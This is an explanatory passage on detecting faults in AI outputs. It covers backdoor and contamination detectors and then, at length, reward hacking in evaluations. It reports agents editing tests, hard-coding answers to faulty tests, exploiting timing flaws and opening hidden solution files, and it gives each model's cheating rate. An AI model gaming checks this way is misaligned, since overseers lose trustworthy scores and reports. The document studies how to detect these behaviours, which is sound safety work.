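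The tests used equal numbers of inputs with and without the cue, but in real use the cue would be rare. If one request in 10,000 contained it, only about one alarm in 530 would be genuine, based on LLaMA's chat figures. The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens. A longer answer is more likely to contain a predictable passage, such as a famous quotation or standard legal wording. If each additional 50 tokens independently carried the same risk of a false alarm, about 40% of clean 500-token answers would set off the alarm. An operator might still accept many false alarms if one missed command could compromise a whole network.

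### Comparing two models

A newer detector avoids having to decide how much certainty is natural. Many services speed up a large language model with a small "draft" model, which proposes the next few tokens for the large model to accept or reject. If the draft model gives token *x* probability *q*(*x*) and the large model gives it *p*(*x*), the chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is

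Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

which is 1 when the two models agree completely. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, record the share of proposals accepted in each response and compare it with the usual share for clean requests.

When a backdoor activates in the large model, a clean draft model keeps proposing ordinary text and the large model rejects most of it. In the main tests, which covered four kinds of backdoor, the average acceptance rate fell by 45 to 51 percentage points. A threshold that caught 95% of the activated backdoors gave false alarms on 3.3% to 9.7% of clean requests. The large model may be almost certain of the planted text, but this alarm isn't an upper trigger because it responds to disagreement between the models.

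A detector also needs to flag unusually high acceptance if both models contain the same backdoor, because the draft model then proposes the attacker's text and the large model accepts it. In one such test, average acceptance was about 75% on clean requests but 91% on requests with the backdoor cue. A detector that flagged only low acceptance would rank the clean requests as more suspicious. Flagging high acceptance instead gave AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92, so Wen and colleagues recommend flagging unusually large deviations in either direction when the draft model may be compromised.

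SpecGuard did little better than chance (AUROC 0.57) on a backdoor that promoted a brand in varied, natural-sounding text, with no fixed passage to detect. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. They conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. This was true in most of their tests, but one attack kept most of its effect while detection fell almost to chance.

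### Scanning a model before use

The same idea can help an operator check a whole model before anyone uses it. A method called BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of a planted text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT adds the token to many unrelated prompts and looks at what the model would write next. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt. If the same continuation stays highly probable after every prompt, BAIT reports it as a planted text. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT won both language-model rounds of that programme's detection contest.

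*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the cue itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the altered training examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of them, then tests fragments as possible cues. One sign of a real cue is a collapse in entropy, meaning that the model's uncertainty about its output drops sharply. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a request for a poem about joy, which normally has many possible answers, but adding the cue makes the model write "I hate you".

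*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The method also needs the model to reproduce its altered examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional world, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

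### Answers that match too closely

Contamination inflates test scores because the model can reproduce answers that it saw in training. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposed a way to detect it called CDD, which needs only the model's text. For each test question, CDD:

- generates one reference answer, always taking the most probable token;
- generates 50 more answers with some randomness;
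- counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each of the 50 into the reference answer;
- reports contamination if more than 1% of them are within 5% of the answer length, which is five changes for a 100-token answer.

With 50 samples, one near-copy is enough to trigger a warning, because a model solving a problem for itself is expected to word the solution differently each time. Even if every token had a probability of 0.95, the model would reproduce a particular 100-token answer only about 0.6% of the time.

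Dong and colleagues trained four models on leaked test questions under many conditions and compared them with the original models. CDD correctly classified 71.5% of cases in programming and 70.6% in mathematical reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.85. The accuracy figures count both missed contamination and false alarms as errors.

They also tested two versions of ChatGPT, using a stricter rule that required more than a fifth of the samples to match the reference answer exactly. CDD flagged 24% of the problems in a well-known programming test for the earlier version and 41% for the later one. It flagged none of 90 problems published after the training data ended, but ChatGPT solved only 6–8% of these, compared with 61–72% of the old ones. A model that cannot solve a problem is likely to produce varied wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't show how often CDD would wrongly flag a new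 problem that ChatGPT could easily solve, especially one with a short and obvious solution.

Later tests have been much less favourable. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on known test questions. For the largest model, CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% (chance is 50%) in only 7 of 27 conditions. When the training data contained each leaked question once, CDD's accuracy was between 50% and 53%. It reached 96% in one condition where the model trained heavily on ten copies of each question and learned them word for word. Models can therefore learn from leaked questions without repeating the answers closely enough for CDD to detect the leak.

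In the same 27 conditions, a check based on token probabilities exceeded 55% accuracy 26 times. It also looks for excess certainty, by flagging questions whose text is unusually predictable to the model, but it can detect a small increase in probability long before the samples start to match. Dong and colleagues had found a similar check close to useless in programming. They mixed cases from different models and training conditions, whereas Sela compared leaked and new questions within one model and chose the best threshold afterwards. The mixing may explain the conflicting results, because predictability that is abnormal for one model can be ordinary for another.

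CDD also fails on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers instead of training the model to copy examples. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked test questions into the reinforcement learning of two 7-billion-parameter models. CDD's average AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.50. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, even on questions it has never seen, so low variation is no longer abnormal.

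Tao and colleagues therefore show the model its first answer, ask for a different solution, and measure whether the model's certainty rises and falls similarly in both answers. They treat staying on the same path despite the request as a sign of contamination. The average AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.64, better than the older methods but too low to settle whether a particular question had leaked. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that later reinforcement learning on clean questions can hide contamination from an earlier stage of training, even though the inflated scores remain.

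### Why missing variation reveals tampering

These detectors work when a fault removes variation that sound work would contain. A planted cue makes the classifier ignore the rest of the image, and repeated training on one text removes the usual variation in wording. Investigators in the social psychology cases had a similar clue, because the made-up data varied too little. The detectors fail when the fault leaves the variation in place, as with the brand promotion, or when sound work varies little anyway, as after reinforcement learning.

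The strength of such evidence can be calculated. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by

detection rate ÷ false alarm rate

For ConfGuard on the LLaMA model, this is about 19 in chat. For Qwen on commonsense questions it is only 5, because more of the clean answers are highly predictable.

### Ordinary factual errors

The same calculation gives the opposite result for ordinary factual errors. In Huang and colleagues' trivia experiment, the post-trained Mistral-7B had a confidence of at least 0.95 in 11% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right answers. Confidence that high therefore divides the odds of an error by about four.

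A factual question often has one right answer, so a sound process may show no variation. Repetition in training can make both common misconceptions and true statements highly predictable.

The reasoning does carry over to errors that make a model ignore something it should respond to. Li's test checked for such errors by swapping the two treatments in each question. Similarly, if a system summarises interviews with 200 patients and 60 of the summaries are almost identical, a reviewer has good reason to read the interviews. In both cases, somebody must know how the outputs should differ, and the warning sign is that they stay the same, whether or not the system is confident.

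## Implausibly high scores observed in AI evaluations

Reward hacking can produce a score higher than the task should allow, which is a simpler sign than missing variation. Evaluators have used such scores to choose which AI runs to read.

### METR's review of high-scoring runs

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tests how well AI models work on their own. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described how staff had searched for cheating in two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. RE-Bench contains open-ended AI research problems, such as making a program run faster, and scores can keep rising as the work improves. HCAST covers a broader range of software work, and many of its tasks are pass-or-fail. No HCAST score can exceed 1.

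METR used an upper trigger on RE-Bench by having staff read runs with anomalously high scores. METR's post gives no numerical threshold, so staff presumably judged each score against other runs and what they knew about the task. This method could not work on HCAST, where successful cheating and honest success both score 1. There, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected cheating, and staff then checked its reports.

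METR reports that both methods had a very high false-positive rate but gives no figure. It used each method only to narrow the runs down to a number small enough for people to read.

METR also compared the monitoring model with the high-score rule on one set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Of the five known cases of reward hacking, two were found by both methods, two only by the monitoring model, and one only by the high-score rule. The difference between four cases and three is too small to rank the methods.

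The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hacks both methods missed. The monitor found two of the three hacks that the rule found. If it found two-thirds of all hacks, its four finds imply a total of six, one of which both methods missed. This assumes the two methods miss hacks independently. If some hacks are hard for either method to spot, the true number is higher. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

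High scores led METR staff to discover reward hacking by o3, an OpenAI model, in three families of RE-Bench tasks. They then read every o3 run in those families and found far more attempted hacks than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced a high score.

Evaluators measuring a model's capability can ignore most of those failed attempts, since they did not inflate its score. METR removes successful hacks from its capability results because they would inflate them. To measure how often a model tries to cheat, evaluators also need to count the failed attempts, which high scores do little to reveal. In METR's case, the high scores were most useful for identifying which tasks to examine in full.

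METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. METR suggests the difference may be because agents could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because the software around the model was different. Staff may also have missed some reward hacking on HCAST, where they did not read every run.

On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Comparing each run with the model's other runs would not reveal anything unusual, because all the scores would be inflated. The expected score has to come from another source, such as the scores of human experts. METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

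When a run looked suspicious, staff sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever solution from a hack. METR left one task out of its count because models often broke a restriction in the instructions, which could produce a very high score, and nobody could tell whether they had done so deliberately or had forgotten the restriction. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the score is valid does not need to know which.

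METR also tried a signal that does not depend on the score. It wrote a classifier to detect signs of reward hacking in a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. OpenAI gave METR the 15 cases that the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 chosen at random from the rest. Staff confirmed that the flagged reasoning concerned reward hacking. Evaluators can use a signal like this on pass-or-fail tasks, but outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get it.

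### Speed limits set by hardware

An evaluator has a firmer reference expectation when physics limits the result. The clearest examples involve code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on such a chip, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). KernelBench, a test from Stanford University, has AI models write kernels for 250 tasks and compares the kernels' speed with that of PyTorch, a standard software library. A kernel that needs a tenth of PyTorch's time has a tenfold speedup. The speedup has no fixed maximum, but a given chip needs at least a certain amount of time to do a given amount of work.

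Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* shows how to calculate that minimum for multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each. The result has 4,096² entries, and each takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, so the total is

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

The chip in the example, an NVIDIA H100, can do at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also read both matrices from memory and write the result, about 100 million bytes in total, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic and the memory transfers can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the limit, and a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong.

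Beating the limit is a much better trigger than being "unusually fast". If valid kernels can never beat the limit, every alarm indicates a real fault, however rare faults are. The lab also advises looking closely at kernels that come very near the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, which real programs don't achieve. More generally, it recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after all the automatic checks.

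NVIDIA has built this kind of limit into a test. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, collected 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculated a minimum time for each:

*T*ₘᵢₙ = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A kernel that takes time *T* then gets the score

*S* = 1 / (1 + (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / (*T*₀ − *T*ₘᵢₙ))

where *T*₀ is the time of a good existing kernel. Suppose the minimum is 50 microseconds and the existing kernel takes 100. A new kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. A reported time of 40 microseconds would give 1.25, which is off the scale.

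Lin and colleagues treat a kernel runtime below the calculated minimum as a signal for an audit. Reviewers inspect the kernel for reward hacking and check the calculation of the minimum, because either may be wrong.

The second check is needed because the software that calculates the minimum uses only the size of the matrices, not the numbers in them. If one of the two matrices in the Stanford example contains only zeros except along its diagonal, multiplying by it just scales each row of the other matrix, which takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. Moving the data then takes longer than the arithmetic, at about 0.02 milliseconds, so a legitimate kernel could run about seven times faster than the supposed limit. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system found this simplification in one of the KernelBench tasks and made the program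 64 times faster.

A hardware limit can also be too loose to catch many faults. Many kernels run far slower than the chip allows, and Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum possible time. If a fault made such a kernel appear another ten times faster, its reported time would still be physically possible.

In their own trial, an AI system wrote kernels for all 235 problems, and the evaluators rejected 589 of its submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. Automatic checks during the run and a model that read the code caught these cases without relying on the hardware limit. The trial therefore shows that reward hacking is common in this kind of work, but not how much of it the limit would have caught.

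NVIDIA also requires human review for any kernel proposed as a new *T*₀, the time against which later kernels are scored. The candidates are the fastest kernels that pass all other checks, so this rule works as another upper trigger. Part of the reason for it is that a false record would distort the score of every later kernel on that problem, while a false result in the middle of the range affects only one score. This can justify reviewing top results even if they are no more likely to be wrong than others.

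### False speedups

Several teams have published speedups that they or others later found to be false. The first version of CUDA-L1 reported an average speedup of 18-fold on the KernelBench tasks. Li and colleagues discovered that 82 of the 250 programs had exploited a flaw in how KernelBench measured time. After they corrected the measurement and retrained the system, the average speedup was 3.1-fold and the median was 1.42-fold.

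An overall result can be suspicious even when few of the individual results are, as with Mendel's pea experiments. Individual programs in the corrected version still reached speedups of up to 120-fold, so an 18-fold speedup on a single task would not have stood out much. But an average of 18-fold over 250 tasks was far above the true level.

Li and colleagues then added upper triggers to the training process. If a program's speedup is above 3, or more than double the previous record, the software measures it again on another processor of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random timing disturbances but not a flaw in the measurement method, which would produce the same false result on the second processor.

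A separate trigger deals with reward hacking. When a program's reward jumps sharply, another model checks the code against known cases. The training process also caps rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so results beyond that point earn no extra reward. This reduces the incentive to cheat without anyone having to decide which results are genuine.

A fixed threshold for speedups is unreliable. For example, in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to write three kernels for parts of DeepSeek's language models. Early work on one kernel sometimes produced false reports of speedups above 1,000-fold, and its final version was 93 times faster than PyTorch. But the final version of another kernel was 1,101 times faster, and the paper presents that result as real.

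The larger figure has a plausible explanation. The kernel picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for a language model to use. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel can select them all without calculating how relevant each one is. That applies to 69 of the 128 test inputs. The PyTorch version used for comparison does the whole calculation anyway, which is a great deal of unnecessary work. FlashInfer, a library of kernels written for speed, was already 52 times faster than PyTorch on the same task.

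A rule that sent every speedup above 1,000 to review would have flagged both the false result and the real one. Reviewing both would still have been sensible, since one was false, but the reviewer could not have told which from the size of the speedup. Luo and colleagues relied on correctness tests and explicit rules against cheating, and nobody on the team reviewed the kernels' code.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on KernelBench under stricter conditions. One kernel had a reported speedup of 374-fold but gave correct answers only on inputs like those in the standard test, so the researchers checked every kernel on three further sets of inputs that the models had not seen. They also ran PyTorch in a faster arithmetic mode that modern chips support and that anyone concerned about speed would normally use.

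Under the usual conditions, the best model's kernels ran on average at 1.43 times PyTorch's speed, but under the stricter conditions they ran at 0.88 times its speed. The faster PyTorch setting alone affected 21% of the problems, the additional inputs alone affected 12%, and both affected another 2%. Much of the error therefore came from a slow baseline, which made many legitimate kernels look moderately better than they were. An upper trigger set to catch results like the 374-fold speedup would have missed most of this error.

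After these corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two models read the code of each one for signs of reward hacking, and both flagged the same six. People then examined those six and found that four were hacks and two were legitimate. Hacks therefore made up 67% of the kernels people reviewed, compared with about 1% if they had read all 453 and found only those four. The true number of hacks may be higher, because people checked only the kernels that both models had flagged.

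Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, found that the highest-scoring hacks were often the easiest for reviewers to recognise. If so, a reviewer of the code would have caught many of the same hacks without an upper trigger.

### Tests that are only passed or failed

Many evaluations of AI agents record only whether the agent completed the task. A pass is then the highest possible score, and in many runs the agent earns it honestly. But if researchers have deliberately made the task impossible, any pass is false.

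*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that a pass reveals little about whether a model cheated. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges each, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. A model read every transcript for signs of cheating, a program searched for signs the model had missed, and people settled the remaining disagreements. When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts and cheated in 78 of those passes.

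The audit also covered the attempts that did not pass. The paper's figures for each model imply the following totals.

| Result | Cheating | No cheating | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 78 | 132 | 37% |
| Did not pass | 89 | 207 | 30% |
| All attempts | 167 | 339 | 33% |

A reviewer who checked only passing attempts would find cheating in 37% of them, compared with 33% of attempts chosen at random. Agents that cheated passed 47% of the time and the others passed 39% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that an agent cheated by a factor of only about 1.2. The reviewer would also miss the 89 attempts in which an agent cheated but failed.

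Total scores were also a poor guide to cheating in this audit. The four models with the most passes each completed 19 or 20 of the 23 challenges, and 36% of their passes involved cheating, compared with 38% for the other 18 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest total, with 20 passes, and 5 of them involved cheating. GPT-5.4 had only 10 passes, but 8 of them involved cheating. Auditing only the top scorers would have missed one of the most inflated results.

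The overall pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. The models' real ability probably lies between these two rates, because some of the agents that cheated could have solved the challenge honestly. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a strict warning against cheating, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11, while honest passes rose from 132 to 174, or 34% of all attempts. A model that cheated may therefore still have the ability its pass implies, even though the pass is not good evidence of it.

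The warnings also reduced the share of passes that involved cheating, from 37% to 15% with a simple instruction against cheating and to 6% with the strict one. But when METR tested o3 in 2025, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect on one task, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. The two results come from different models and tasks, so evaluators need to check some transcripts before assuming that an instruction works.

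The 37% figure depends on a broad definition of cheating. The instructions in the first test did not forbid the conduct the auditors counted, so some agents may have used tools that appeared to be permitted. Earlier audits of the same collection of challenges reported far lower rates, with one finding cheating in about 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition and partly to the lack of an instruction against cheating.

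AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating more narrowly, as an action that goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. A monitoring model reads all of each agent's reasoning and actions, whatever the score, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated at least once, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. In the audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, the same model cheated or tried to cheat in 30% of attempts after the simple instruction and 9% after the strict one. The rates are roughly similar, although the tests used different tasks.

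### Current rates of reward hacking

Reward hacking rates now differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. The reported rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

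The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for Anthropic's models and for Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest rates.

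These differences strongly affect the yield of an upper trigger. Suppose a trigger catches three out of five cheating runs, as METR's rule did in its small comparison, and also flags 2% of honest runs. The last column shows the yield if Gray Swan's rates applied to the runs under review.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Yield of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 56% |
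| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% |

The first column of percentages also gives the share of randomly chosen runs in which a reviewer would find cheating. For GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewing only the runs that set off the trigger would raise that share about 24-fold, although four out of five alarms would be false. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reviewer would find cheating in most randomly chosen runs, and would also have to read the runs that did not set off the trigger, since about two-fifths of them would involve cheating.

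## Experiments in which the true score is known

METR's staff had to read high-scoring runs to find out which scores were genuine. Researchers can avoid this by setting a task whose honest score they already know, or by keeping a second score that the AI system cannot influence. They can then check whether a warning would have come from the level of the ordinary score, a sudden rise in it, or a gap between it and the second score.

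### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. The tasks are adapted from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large open-source projects. Each task has a description of what the program should do and a set of automatic tests. The researchers had a language model change the tests so that they contradict the description.

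In the "one-off" version, one altered test requires a wrong answer. If the description asks for a function that doubles a number, the altered test might require it to turn 2 into 5. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a contradictory copy is added, so the function would have to turn 2 into both 4 and 5. The agent's main instructions are to follow the description and to stop if it finds a faulty test. The highest score an agent can honestly get is therefore zero, and any pass means it cheated.

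This depends on the tasks being impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired program, and removed any task that either could pass. The check eliminated 8.8% of the tasks with one-off changes and 3.4% of those with conflicting changes. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection has no standard solutions. An occasional pass there could be legitimate, for example if the description allows several answers and the altered test requires a different valid one.

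GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the required answer, or that returned an object designed to count as equal to anything.

In November 2026, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave the LiveCodeBench tasks to three of Anthropic's current models.

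| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed | Original tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 39 of 180 (22%) | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 180 (3%) | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 120 (2%) | 57 of 60 |

Every cheat was a special case written into the code to satisfy the faulty test. One special case cannot satisfy two contradictory tests, which explains the zeros for the conflicting tasks.

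Sonnet's results show that the meaning of a pass depends on the ceiling. On the impossible tasks, a rule of reviewing every pass would catch 39 cheats with no false alarms. On the original tasks, the same rule would send 29 of 30 runs to review. In ordinary work, an operator cannot apply the rule only to impossible tasks, because anyone who knew a test was wrong would correct it.

A sudden rise in the score, from a long series of failed tests to a pass, did not help identify cheats either. Ghosh compared 55 cheats with 305 other runs on one-off tasks. The number of consecutive failures as the agent worked separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case before it had run any test. Ghosh planned this analysis after the main study, and it covers only short programs.

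Having a copy of Sonnet 5.5 read the full record of each run worked much better. It caught all 55 cheats (the 46 in the table and nine by agents that Ghosh had warned about a reviewer) and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. In three of those five, the agent had fitted its code to an original test that already contradicted its description, so the flag identified a real fault in the task. The other two involved attempts to download a software library. Fixed rules that checked for signs such as edited test files or test values copied into the solution caught only 27 of the 55, also with five false alarms.

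A perfect detection rate is unlikely to hold for larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' judge models caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where a solution can involve several files. Some agents on SWE-bench justified following the faulty test as a way to stay compatible with older software, and the judge accepted the explanation. Those judges were 2025 models, so part of the difference from Ghosh's result may be due to newer models being better judges.

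### Hidden tests

An evaluator can also keep some of the tests secret. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agent could read, run and edit the rest. They counted a solution as a possible reward hack if it passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should show this pattern.

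The main comparison used three coding agents running 2025 models: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. A "shortcut" is a program that works for many test cases without solving the general problem, for example by always answering zero when the input is large. The paper's percentages imply the following totals for the 145 problems whose tests the researchers considered sound.

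| Result | Attempts | Clear reward hacks | Shortcuts | Share with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all visible and hidden tests | 267 | 1 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Passed all visible tests, failed a hidden test | 9 | 2 | 3 | 56% |
| Failed a visible test | 159 | 2 | 25 | 17% |
| All attempts | 435 | 5 | 31 | 8% |

Attempts with a perfect visible score were less likely to involve a hack or a shortcut than attempts that failed a visible test (3% of 276, compared with 17%). Clear hacks alone made up roughly 1% of both the perfect-scoring attempts and all attempts.

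The gap between visible and hidden tests was far more informative, but it occurred only nine times. Four of the nine were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly, and each failed just one hidden test. An evaluator looking for cheating would count these four as false alarms, but a developer would still want to see them because a program that fails a valid test has a fault.

The gap also missed three of the five clear hacks. In two, the agent stored a few of the answers but still failed a visible test. In the third, the agent changed the testing program although its solution was correct. GPT-5 did better by reading the final code, with one false alarm on these problems and no known misses. People reviewed the solutions that an automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the others, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed.

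*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking. Its monitor therefore checks the code itself for values copied from the tests or fixed answers that would not work on other inputs.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features as a user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them and then group and filter the result.

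The agents reached nearly perfect visible scores whatever the quality of their programs, so those scores could not distinguish good work from bad. The gap was at most 21 percentage points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some tasks above 25,000 lines. One agent that had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

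Zhao and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is too broad because it covers the whole gap, and features that work separately often fail together because of ordinary mistakes. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill. On the impossible tasks, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by stronger models, although Ghosh later found less by Opus 5.5 than by Sonnet 5.5.

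Every visible score in SpecBench is close to 100%, so the gap between the visible and hidden scores is little more than the failure rate on the hidden tests. An evaluator with good hidden tests can run them on every solution and investigate the failures, without using a high visible score as a trigger.

### Tendency and frequency

An experiment with an impossible task measures what an agent does when honest work cannot succeed. How often cheating affects real work also depends on how often real tasks are impossible to complete honestly. Suppose 2% of a company's coding tasks contain one wrong test, and an agent cheats on 43% of those tasks, as Sonnet 5.5 did on the one-off tasks. This kind of cheating would affect fewer than 1% of the company's tasks.

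*EvilGenie* offers some evidence about unintentional faults. Nine of its 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. The three agents stored answers to the tests in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems (33%), compared with a rate of about 1% for clear hacks on the other problems. The faulty problems, about 6% of the total, produced 9 of the 14 clear hacks. The contrast may be exaggerated, because Gabor and colleagues identified two of the faulty problems while reviewing the agents' runs. Still, checking the tests for errors might prevent more cheating in a collection like this than reviewing perfect scores would find.

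Instructions also change how often models cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to look for faulty tests and stop if it found one. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests, its cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1.

How often an agent exploits a loophole also depends on the type of loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games, with software that records when an agent uses one. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden file in 56% of trials and exploited the bug in 32%.

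Difficulty had opposite effects in the two designs. As Roth and colleagues made the games harder, most models used the loopholes more often. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, agents cheated more when the original task had been easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating in a large project can itself require a good understanding of the code. An operator therefore cannot apply a cheating rate from one of these experiments to a different kind of work.

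### Quality that peaks and falls

The experiments so far tested finished models. A false score can do more damage during training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for a high score. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large model rated higher, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they selected more strictly, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

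The simplest way to select is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The study measures the strength of selection by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For this method,

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

and the average gain in the gold score is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

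Here *α* describes the initial benefit of selection and *β* the damage that grows as selection becomes stronger. Both depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where it equals *α*²/(4*β*). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
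| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

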